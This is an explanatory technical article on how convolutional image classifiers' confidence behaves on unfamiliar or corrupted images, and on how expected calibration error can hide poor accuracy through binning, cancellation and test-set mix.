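# Calibration of convolutional networks on unfamiliar images, and how expected calibration error can mislead

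## Confidence, calibration error and the kinds of unfamiliar image

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as species of animal or stages of an eye disease. Convolutional neural networks were the standard image classifiers for much of the 2010s and remain common. With each answer, such a network gives a confidence between 0 and 1, which people usually read as the probability that the answer is right. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the examples of a car that should rely on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure of an obstacle, and a diagnostic system that should hand the case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both safeguards fail if the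 network remains highly confident when its answers are wrong.

A network's accuracy often falls on pictures unlike those in its training data, while its confidence falls much less or hardly at all. Researchers usually measure this mismatch with a single statistic, the expected calibration error (ECE). However, ECE can stay low while accuracy drops, and it has no agreed meaning for a picture that belongs to none of the network's classes.

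### From picture to confidence

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides small arrays of weights, called filters, across the grid. At each position, the filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds the products, so its output is large wherever the picture contains the pattern the weights describe (in the early layers, an edge or a patch of colour). Later layers apply the same operation to the outputs of earlier ones. This produces a list of numbers, the feature vector, which a last layer turns into one raw score, or logit, per class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability.

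The softmax function makes the conversion. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The answer is "dog", with a confidence of 0.84.

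Only the differences between logits matter, so 104, 102 and 101 would give the same result. The probabilities add up to 1 over the classes on the list, whatever the picture shows. Given a photograph of a teapot, the network still divides a total probability of 1 among dog, cat and horse, and its confidence cannot fall below 1/K.

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, write each logit as the product of the feature vector's length, the class weight vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Lengthening the feature vector without changing its direction therefore multiplies all the logits by the same factor. This raises the confidence without changing the predicted class, so an image can get high confidence even when the angles favour one class only slightly.

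### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where Ŷ is the network's answer, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. In words: of all the pictures that get confidence p, a fraction p get the right answer. The probability runs over a population of pictures and their labels, which makes calibration a property of a network and a population together. One and the same network, without a change to any weight, may be well calibrated on street scenes in clear weather and badly calibrated on the same streets in fog.

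The condition applies only to the top class. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) also gives a stricter version, in which every entry of the probability vector must match the frequency of its class, but uses the top-class version because it is more practical. The difference can matter, as Pavlovic (2025) shows in *Understanding Model Calibration* with two models that give the same confidence to "no creature" for one picture but divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". The designer of a self-driving car would want to tell these outputs apart, but a measure based only on confidence treats them as equal.

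Nobody can check the condition directly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two pictures in a finite test set share a value. The usual remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, sort the pictures into them by confidence, and compute the accuracy and mean confidence in each bin. A plot of accuracy against confidence is called a reliability diagram. If calibration is perfect, the points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many pictures each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few pictures.

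ECE puts the numbers of pictures back in. With M bins and n pictures,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |B_m| is the number of pictures in bin m, acc(B_m) their accuracy and conf(B_m) their mean confidence. Take a test set of 1,000 images that fall into three bins:

| Mean confidence | Images | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
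|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.95 | 700 | 630 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The last column adds up to 0.06, an ECE of 6 percentage points. The middle bin has the widest gap but contributes only a third of the total, because it holds only a fifth of the images. In this example ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy (0.87 − 0.81), but only because the gap has the same sign in every bin. The maximum calibration error is the widest gap in any bin, here 10 points. Guo and colleagues found it very sensitive to the choice of bins, a weakness that ECE shares to some degree.

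### Other scores for the same answers

ECE compares confidence with accuracy but doesn't measure discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 1,000 answers in the table have an AUROC of about 0.71. Work on detecting unfamiliar images uses the same statistic on different groups. In *OpenOOD*, a benchmark for such detectors, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) interpret it as the chance that a familiar image gets a higher score than an unfamiliar one. Anyone comparing AUROC figures from two papers therefore needs to know which two groups each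 figure compares.

The risk-coverage curve shows something more practical, the error rate that remains if the network gives only its most confident answers. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and risk is the error rate on those images. In the example, answering every image gives a risk of 19%. Keeping only the 700 most confident answers lowers the risk to 10%, at a coverage of 70%.

Two further scores use the whole probability vector. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), averaged over the images. Log loss, or negative log likelihood, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the picture with "dog" at 0.844, the Brier score is 0.04 if the picture shows a dog and 1.50 if it shows a cat, and the log loss is 0.17 or 2.17. Both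 are proper scores, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out that the Brier score needs no bins. However, both scores mix calibration with sharpness, which is roughly how strongly the probabilities favour one class, so a worse score alone is not enough to determine which of the two has worsened.

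### Where ECE came from, and how it became standard

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced ECE and the maximum calibration error in *Binary Classifier Calibration*. Most later authors cite the same researchers' 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. In both papers they studied two-class classifiers (support vector machines, logistic regression and naive Bayes) and did not test a convolutional network. Their ECE used ten bins and compared the predicted probability of the positive class with the actual frequency of positives, so a prediction of 0.1 could be perfectly calibrated. The version now commonly used for images compares confidence in the predicted class with accuracy, and for a two-class network that confidence is never below 0.5.

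One simulation by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues shows why they wanted a measure separate from accuracy and AUROC. A support vector machine suited to the data got 99% of the cases right and ranked them almost perfectly, with an AUROC that rounded to 1.00, but its ECE was 0.14. After they recalibrated its outputs, the ECE rounded to zero, while accuracy and AUROC were the same to two decimals.

It was the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues that brought ECE to deep networks and made it the common currency. They worked with several collections of images, four of which recur throughout the literature on calibration:

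- **CIFAR-10**: small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- **CIFAR-100**: photographs of the same size and number, in 100 classes.
- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers): digits cropped from Google Street View, also 32 by 32 pixels, with 26,032 test images.
- **ImageNet**: about 1.3 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes.

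Their best-known comparison set an old convolutional network beside a then-modern one on CIFAR-100. The old one was LeNet-5, a five-layer design from 1998. The modern one was ResNet-110, a 110-layer network of a type published in 2016. With 15 bins, the results were these:

| Network | Error rate | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
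| ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |

ResNet-110 made far fewer mistakes, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by far more. Guo and colleagues found that ECE was higher in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network during training) or weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim to have shown causes, but they suggested a mechanism. Training minimises log loss, and once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident in answers that are already right. In one training run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test images rose.

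Log loss, a proper score for which lower is better, ranked the two networks differently from ECE. Before any correction, it was 1.50 for ResNet-110 and 1.66 for LeNet-5, although ResNet-110's ECE was more than three times as high. ResNet-110 had the better log loss because its greater accuracy outweighed its overconfidence.

The last column of the table shows the effect of temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended. It divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 turns the logits 4, 2 and 1 into 2, 1 and 0.5, which lowers the confidence in "dog" from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature of 0.5 raises it from 0.84 to 0.98. The order of the classes does not change, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. The best T is the value that gives the lowest log loss on held-out images with known labels.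 The researchers were surprised that a single number could remove most of the error, and they concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was simple and nearly one-dimensional.

The 2017 finding no longer describes networks in general. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) contrasts it with the 2021 work of Minderer and colleagues, who argued that the networks of that year were calibrated, and notes that the meaning of "deep neural network" had changed in between. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad collections of data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. They still call ECE the most popular measure of calibration.

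Guo and colleagues (2017) took their training, validation and test images from the same distribution, and that assumption matters more here than the age of their networks. A temperature fitted this way corrects the overconfidence found in the held-out images, but the procedure has no means of estimating how much more correction is needed when the images change. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite and other Earth-observation images, one model's ECE on cloud-corrupted images was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, with the temperature fitted on clean images.

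### Four kinds of unfamiliar image

Distribution shift is any difference between the images a network was trained on and those it later processes. The term covers both unfamiliar images that belong to one of the network's classes and those that belong to none of them. The concept of calibration depends on this distinction.

| Kind of shift | Example, for a classifier of animals | Does a right answer exist? |
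|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A dog, photographed through fog | Yes, "dog" |
| Unseen subtype | A breed of dog absent from training | Yes, "dog" |
| Near out-of-distribution (near-OOD) | A wolf, where the list has "dog" but not "wolf" | No |
| Far out-of-distribution (far-OOD) | A house number | No |

Corruption degrades an image without changing its correct label. The standard test is CIFAR-10-C, which consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar damage added at graded levels of severity. At the worst levels even a person might not recognize the object, but one of the ten labels is still correct, so accuracy has its usual meaning.

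A photograph of an unseen subtype may be perfectly sharp but show a kind of thing that was not in the training images. Roschewitz and colleagues study this as sub-population shift, using two collections, Living17 and Entity30, which have 17 and 30 broad classes and test on subtypes left out of training. A network that has learned what dogs have in common can classify a new breed correctly, but one that has relied on the look of particular breeds may not.

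Near-OOD images belong to new classes that resemble the old ones in content and style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the usual examples are the photographs in CIFAR-100. If none of the images shows an old class, every answer the network can give is wrong and its accuracy is necessarily zero. Yang and colleagues therefore removed 1,207 pictures of CIFAR-10 classes from Tiny ImageNet, another near-OOD collection for CIFAR-10.

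Far-OOD images differ from the training images in style as well as in class. A standard example is house numbers from SVHN shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. None of the network's classes is correct here either, but the images look so different from the training images that one might expect the difference to show in the network's outputs.

The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD is partly a matter of convention. Yang and colleagues count FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as near-OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits because the two datasets have a similar background style. The lists have also changed since 2022, when the far-OOD sets for ImageNet did not include iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Version 1.5 of the same benchmark lists it as far-OOD, according to *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026).

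Terms also vary between papers. Many authors call it covariate shift when the look of the images changes but the classes do not, and semantic shift (Tian and colleagues say concept shift) when new classes appear. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because a classifier should get them right, whereas Tian and colleagues count them as out-of-distribution, so the two papers would label a photo of a dog in fog differently. Tian and colleagues also note that research on calibration has mostly used covariate shift and research on detection mostly new classes, which helps explain why results from the two literatures are hard to compare.

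The phrase "semantically similar" needs the most care because it fits both an unseen breed of dog and a wolf. Suppose a network answers "dog" with a confidence of 0.9 for a hundred pictures of the new breed and a hundred pictures of wolves. If it is right about ninety pictures of the new breed, it is perfectly calibrated on that set. It is wrong about all the wolves, so its confidence would have to be zero to match its accuracy on them, and softmax cannot produce a confidence of zero.

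## What the arithmetic of ECE shows

ECE is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, with each bin weighted by the number of images in it. Several properties that matter on unfamiliar images follow from this formula, so they hold for any network and any set of images.

### ECE and the signed gap

If the signs stay in, the same average gives the signed gap G, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set:

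$$G = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

Now split the sum. Let O be the contribution of the overconfident bins and U that of the underconfident bins, both counted as positive numbers. Then

$$G = O - U, \qquad \mathrm{ECE} = O + U$$

Neither O nor U can be negative, so ECE is always at least |G|. ECE equals |G| when O or U is zero, which means that every bin errs in the same direction.

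In the earlier table of 1,000 images, all three bins were overconfident, so U was zero and O was the whole 6 points. If the network had instead got 693 of the 700 images in the top bin right (99%, at a mean confidence of 0.95), that bin would have been underconfident. O would be 2.5 points and U 2.8, giving a signed gap of −0.3 points and an ECE of 5.3. Mean confidence and accuracy would almost agree over the whole set, but only because opposite errors in different bins cancel out.

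Solving the two equations for O and U gives O = (ECE + G)/2 and U = (ECE − G)/2. A network's ECE, accuracy and mean confidence are therefore enough to work out how much of the error is overconfidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding split for the exact calibration error, without bins, and a way to estimate each part.

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) proves that the calibration error is at least the absolute signed gap. It writes the gap as the mean confidence of the wrong answers times the error rate, minus the mean doubt about the right answers (1 minus confidence) times the accuracy. If every image in the original table is assigned its bin's mean confidence, the wrong answers have a mean confidence of 0.77 and the right answers a mean doubt of 0.107. The two products are then 0.147 and 0.087, which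 differ by the same 0.06 as before. Perfect calibration requires the products to be equal, so it can coexist with high confidence in wrong answers when there is enough doubt about right answers to balance it.

In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) divided the confidences of trained networks into 100 bins and counted those in which accuracy did not exceed confidence. They found 80 for ImageNet, 95 for CIFAR-100, 94 for STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and 86 for CUB-200 (200 species of bird). Because accuracy exceeds confidence in only a minority of bins, ECE is probably close to the signed gap for such networks, but the counts don't show how many images those bins hold.

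Singh and colleagues then wrongly replace the accuracy in the equation with an expression that contains the AUROC, and conclude that better discrimination lowers ECE. That expression describes the accuracy of a threshold that sorts right answers from wrong ones, averaged over thresholds, not the accuracy of the network. For the 1,000 images it gives 0.57 instead of 0.81, which makes the "ECE" about 30 points instead of 6. Their own hypothetical examples contradict the conclusion. At an accuracy of about 50%, a set of answers with an AUROC of 0.99 has a higher ECE (0.18) than a set with an AUROC of 0.77 (0.06).

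### The error rate as a ceiling

If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so this ECE is at most 1 minus accuracy, which is the error rate. In *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022) prove a version that allows a small share of exceptions. They interpret the bounds to mean that an accurate classifier cannot be overconfident by much, and remark that, to their knowledge, nobody had explicitly stated these simple bounds before.

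A network that is right 98% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 1.00 has an ECE of only 2 points, even though its confidence never distinguishes a safe answer from a doubtful one. A network with an accuracy of 70% and a mean confidence of 73%, overconfident in every bin, has an ECE of 3 points and would rank below it. Real ECE figures are also easier to interpret when compared with their ceiling, which for an overconfident network is its error rate. In the 2017 comparison on CIFAR-100, ResNet-110's ECE was at 59% of its ceiling, while that of LeNet-5, an older network with a much higher ceiling, was at only 11%.

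*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where ECE may fall during reinforcement learning simply because accuracy improves. The paper therefore also reports a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and is the quantity O above. O excludes underconfidence, but it still cannot exceed the error rate of the whole set, because the gap in an overconfident bin is at most that bin's error rate.

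The limit is much looser for underconfidence. Panchenko and colleagues show that the ECE of an underconfident classifier can be as large as its accuracy. With K classes the limit is slightly lower, accuracy minus 1/K, because softmax confidence cannot fall below 1/K. A ten-class network with 97% accuracy could thus have an ECE of almost 87 percentage points if temperature scaling with an extremely high temperature reduced every confidence to barely above 0.10.

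Unfamiliar images raise the ceiling. If accuracy falls from 97% to 55%, the largest possible ECE for an overconfident network rises from 3 points to 45. How much of this room the network uses depends on its confidence. For a network that is overconfident in every bin both before and after the shift,

$$\text{rise in ECE} = \text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in mean confidence}$$

When accuracy falls, ECE rises only by the amount that confidence fails to fall with it. If accuracy drops by 40 points and confidence by 10, ECE rises by 30. If confidence also drops by 40, ECE stays the same. A low ECE on familiar images is little help in predicting which of these will happen. For example, a network that always reports a confidence of 1.00 has an ECE of 3 points at 97% accuracy and 45 points at 55%, even though its behaviour has not changed.

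### How training brings a network to its ceiling

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* tracks how networks approach this ceiling during training. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small vision transformer (an image classifier without the usual convolutional layers) to tell cars from trucks. They used images from CIFAR-5m, a large collection of synthetic images sampled from a generative model of CIFAR-10. Training made 100 passes over the same 10,000 images, without the random crops and flips that usually add variety.

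Before about batch 1,000, the network's ECE on test images was below 5 points, although more than 20% of its answers were wrong. At batch 992, most of its predictions had confidence of at least 0.9, and test ECE was rising while test error continued to fall. By batch 4,032, the network made almost no errors on its training images, most of its test predictions were in the top bin, and its test ECE was close to its test error. This follows from the algebra once mean confidence approaches 1. The researchers state that if a network large enough to fit all its training images keeps training with log loss, its test ECE converges to its test error. They attribute the small remaining difference to the finite training time, the final learning rate and the binning.

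Over much of that run, ECE rose while accuracy improved. Someone who chose the version with the lowest test ECE would have kept an early one that made more mistakes. Wenger and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simple network trained on handwritten digits, where ECE began to rise after 20 passes through the data while test error was still falling.

The experiments in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* also suggest a tighter limit on test ECE than the error rate. ECE on the training images was usually close to zero, and the difference between test and training ECE did not exceed the difference between test and training error. This held for convolutional networks such as ResNet and DenseNet as well as for transformers. Networks that trained on fresh images at each pass, and so had little chance to memorise them, had a test ECE of at most 5 points over a wide range of test errors. The paper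 describes this limit as an observed regularity that is not universally true. The test images came from the same synthetic collection as the training images, so the limit may not hold when the kind of image changes.

### Four ways to a low ECE

There are at least four ways a model can have a low or falling ECE despite poor accuracy. The table illustrates them with invented figures. The first two rows assume that the model is either overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin.

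| What happens | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls with accuracy | 95% → 55% | 97% → 58% | 2 → 3 points |
| Initial underconfidence absorbs the loss | 86% → 72% | 77% → 71% | 9 → 1 points |
| The network gives the same uninformative answer to every image | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Errors cancel inside a bin | 96% on familiar images, 64% on unfamiliar | 80% on both | 0 |

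**Confidence falls with accuracy.** The network loses 40 points of accuracy and its confidence falls by 39, so ECE rises by only one point. A paper that reported only ECE would not show that almost half the answers are now wrong. The drop in confidence is still a warning, and an operator can see it without any correct labels.

**Initial underconfidence can make ECE improve under shift.** Here accuracy falls by 14 points and confidence by only 6, yet ECE improves from 9 to 1 because the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) moves from −9 points to −1. Another shift of the same size would bring accuracy to 58% and confidence to 65%, raising ECE to 7. ECE first falls and then rises, although confidence responds equally weakly to both shifts. That weak response is visible in the signed gap from the first shift, because the gap rises by 8 points each time.

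Attempts to improve calibration can cause such underconfidence. Singh and colleagues show that label smoothing, which trains a network with a target slightly below 1 for the correct class, works by reducing confidence in all answers alike. ECE has also fallen under shift in real networks.

A network can have an ECE of zero even when its answers contain no information about the images. Suppose that ten classes are equally common, and that a network names the same class for every image with a confidence of 0.10. It is right a tenth of the time, so its ECE is zero. Wenger and colleagues give a version with two balanced classes and a constant confidence of 0.5. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. A model that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 70%.

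Nobody would deploy these models, but milder forms of the same problem are easy to overlook. Pulling all confidences towards the average accuracy tends to lower ECE, but it can also make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one case, Singh and colleagues found that label smoothing reduced ECE from 4.80 to 3.93 points while the AUROC for right against wrong answers fell from 0.90 to 0.78.

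**Errors cancel inside a bin.** The last row describes 500 familiar images and 500 unfamiliar ones, all with a confidence of 0.80. The network gets 480 of the familiar images right and 320 of the unfamiliar ones, or 800 out of 1,000 in total. Accuracy in the bin is 80%, so ECE is zero, even though confidence is 16 points too low for the familiar images and 16 points too high for the unfamiliar ones. According to *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023), a mixture of over- and underconfident points can make a bin's error look far smaller than it is.

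Finer bins prevent some cancellation. Suppose 500 images have a confidence of 0.94 and are right 99% of the time, and another 500 have a confidence of 1.00 and are right 95% of the time. With 15 bins, all of them fall into the top bin, where the errors of −5 and +5 points cancel. With 100 bins, the two groups fall into different bins and ECE is 5 points. Wenger and colleagues used 100 bins because this problem particularly affects convolutional networks, whose confidences mostly fall into one or two of the usual 15 bins. More bins mean fewer images in each, which makes the estimates noisier. No number of bins can separate the images at 0.80, because their confidences are identical.

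### How the mix of images sets the figure

A pooled ECE also depends on how many images of each kind are in the test set. Suppose that confidence exceeds accuracy by 2 points on familiar images and by 85 points on unrelated ones, where every answer counts as wrong (a convention that is open to dispute). If no bin is underconfident, the pooled ECE is the weighted average of the two gaps. With w as the share of unrelated images,

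$$\mathrm{ECE} = (1-w)\times 2 + w \times 85 \ \text{points}$$

| Share of unrelated images | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 2.8 points |
| 10% | 10.3 points |
| 50% | 43.5 points |

The network is the same in every row. Its ECE would suggest good calibration if 1% of the images were unrelated, and very poor calibration on a benchmark where half were. Neither figure helps someone who doesn't know what share of unrelated images to expect in use.

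If a network is slightly underconfident on familiar images, adding unrelated images that it always gets wrong can lower its ECE and make it appear better calibrated. For example, a network might assign every image a confidence of 0.85 and classify 87% of the familiar images correctly but none of the unrelated ones. Its ECE on the familiar images alone is 2 percentage points. If unrelated images make up 2.3% of the set, overall accuracy drops to 85%, which equals the confidence, so ECE drops to zero.

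If the bins are the same, a pooled ECE is at most the weighted average of the groups' own ECEs, because the pooled gap in each bin is the weighted average of the groups' gaps, and gaps of opposite sign cancel. In the cancellation example, the average ECE is 16 points and the pooled ECE is zero. Separate ECEs for familiar and unfamiliar images therefore preserve information that the pooled figure may lose. A reader who knows the proportion of each kind of image in the field can average the two ECEs with those weights to get an upper limit on the pooled ECE there.

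### Grouping loss

Cancellation can also occur between groups that nobody has named, such as sketches and photographs within one test set. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the general form of the problem, which is called grouping loss. Let Q be the true probability that the answer for a particular image is right, and C the average of Q over all images with the same confidence. Calibration compares C with the confidence. Grouping loss measures how much Q varies around C:

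$$\mathrm{GL} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q - C)^2\bigr]$$

For squared error, the grouping loss is one of the terms that make up the Brier score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate it with a calibrated model that gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6. Exactly 60% of the group have cancer, but it may consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. If the subgroups are of equal size, each true risk is 0.4 away from the average, so the grouping loss is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. For the familiar and unfamiliar images at a confidence of 0.80, the grouping loss is 0.16 squared, or about 0.026. The ECE is zero in both examples.

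Measuring grouping loss is hard because Q is unknown, and each image's label shows only whether the answer was right. The researchers therefore look for regions where accuracy differs from the average. They take the images in one confidence bin and use a decision tree to divide them by the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. They use some of the images to choose the regions and the rest to measure the accuracy in each. After correction for chance variation and bin width, the spread of these accuracies gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because it leaves out variation inside each region.

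Such a lower bound is arguably more useful than the full quantity. If a picture has only one possible label, the answer is either right or wrong and Q is 1 or 0, so some variation is inevitable wherever confidence lies strictly between 0 and 1. The regions isolate the variation associated with visible features of the images, which a better network could in principle have used.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 networks trained on ImageNet. They found substantial grouping loss in most of them on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They found the same effect on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted ImageNet pictures, but little or none on ordinary ImageNet validation images. The regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what type of rendition it showed. These results suggest that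 cancellation is more common on unfamiliar images, where people most need the calibration figure. However, the method gives only a lower bound, so a value near zero doesn't prove that grouping loss is absent on ordinary images.

Recalibrating with isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a value from a rising step function so that confidence matches accuracy on average, did not help. Afterwards ConvNeXt Tiny, a recent convolutional network, was calibrated on ImageNet-R as a whole but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. Any correction that depends on confidence alone gives the same new value to all images with the same old value, so it can't separate two groups that the network gave the same confidence. Temperature scaling can change the order of confidences between images, but it also uses no information about which group an image belongs to.

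### Whether low ECE with low accuracy is a defect

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on half of those days. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) therefore define the goal as reducing calibration error without giving up much accuracy. They note that a classifier that guesses at random could otherwise reach a calibration error of zero.

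The reply is enough for the network whose confidence fell from 97% to 58%, provided that accuracy is also reported and someone acts on the confidence. After such a shift, a diagnostic system that passes doubtful cases to a doctor will pass on more of them, as it should. The reply is also correct about the network that always reports 0.10, but it is of little use there. No threshold on a constant confidence can separate good answers from bad ones, so the user also needs a measure of discrimination.

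The initially underconfident network is well calibrated on the shifted images, with an ECE of 1 point at 72% accuracy. But the fall in its ECE does not show that it is robust to shift, because its confidence fell less than half as much as its accuracy, and a further shift would leave it overconfident.

Where errors cancel, the reply holds only for someone who cares about the total over a fixed mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1 unit and acting on a wrong one loses 3, so acting is worthwhile above a confidence of 0.75. With every confidence at 0.80, the user acts on all 1,000 images and gains an average of 0.20 units per image, as the confidence implies. But the user gains an average of 0.84 units on each familiar image and loses an average of 0.44 on each unfamiliar one. Ignoring the unfamiliar images would more than double the total. If the mix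 shifts to only unfamiliar images, the user will lose an average of 0.44 units per image while the network's confidence stays at 0.80.

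## Controlled experiments with degraded pictures and unseen subtypes

How far a network's confidence will fall when its accuracy does cannot be predicted from the formula for ECE, so researchers have measured it. The simplest experiments use only images that belong to one of the network's classes, so accuracy and ECE keep their usual meaning. A researcher trains a network, then tests it on familiar images and on images that differ in a known way. Since the network is the same in both tests, any change in its results must come from the images. Because the researcher chooses how large the difference is and how many test images have it, the experiment can show how a change of images affects a network trained in a certain way, but not how often that change occurs in use.

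### Degraded pictures

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard collections of degraded pictures, including ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption to existing test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital faults), and most imitate problems that occur in real photography. Gaussian noise can appear in poor light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and frost when ice crystals cover the lens. The software generates a different fog cloud for each image, which adds variety within a severity level. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because they wanted to test how networks perform on kinds of damage that were not in the training data.

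Earlier work with corrupted images scored networks by error rate. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues used the same kind of images to study confidence, in what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of its kind. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images and a 50-layer one on uncorrupted ImageNet images. They then tested the networks on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities, which makes 80 altered versions of each test set.

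Besides the plain networks, they tried several methods meant to improve confidence estimates. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on clean held-out images. For ensembles, they averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. For dropout, they averaged the results of 128 passes, each with a random selection of the network's units switched off. They also tried stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, and versions of dropout and variational inference that needed less computation because they affected only the network's last layer.

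Accuracy and calibration both worsened as severity increased, whichever method they used. The table shows the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted versions, in percentage points:

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
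| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

On a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, then, the plain network's ECE was above 28.8 points.

The scaled networks had a lower ECE than the plain ones at every quartile, although later papers often cite this study as proof that temperature scaling fails under shift. The share of the error that scaling removed did shrink, from about 61% at the median to 38% at the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, and from 46% at the lower quartile to 21% at the upper on ImageNet. (These shares are rough, since the quartiles of two methods need not come from the same corruptions.) The fitted temperature stayed the same while the images got worse and the overconfidence grew. In another of the study's experiments, on a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, ECE under shift was higher with temperature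 scaling than without it at all three quartiles.

Recent work shows the same pattern. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a refined form of temperature scaling and tests it on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. ECE rose steadily as the corruption became more severe for every method tested, including the new one. Ordinary temperature scaling often improved on the uncorrected network but did much worse under severe corruption, especially noise.

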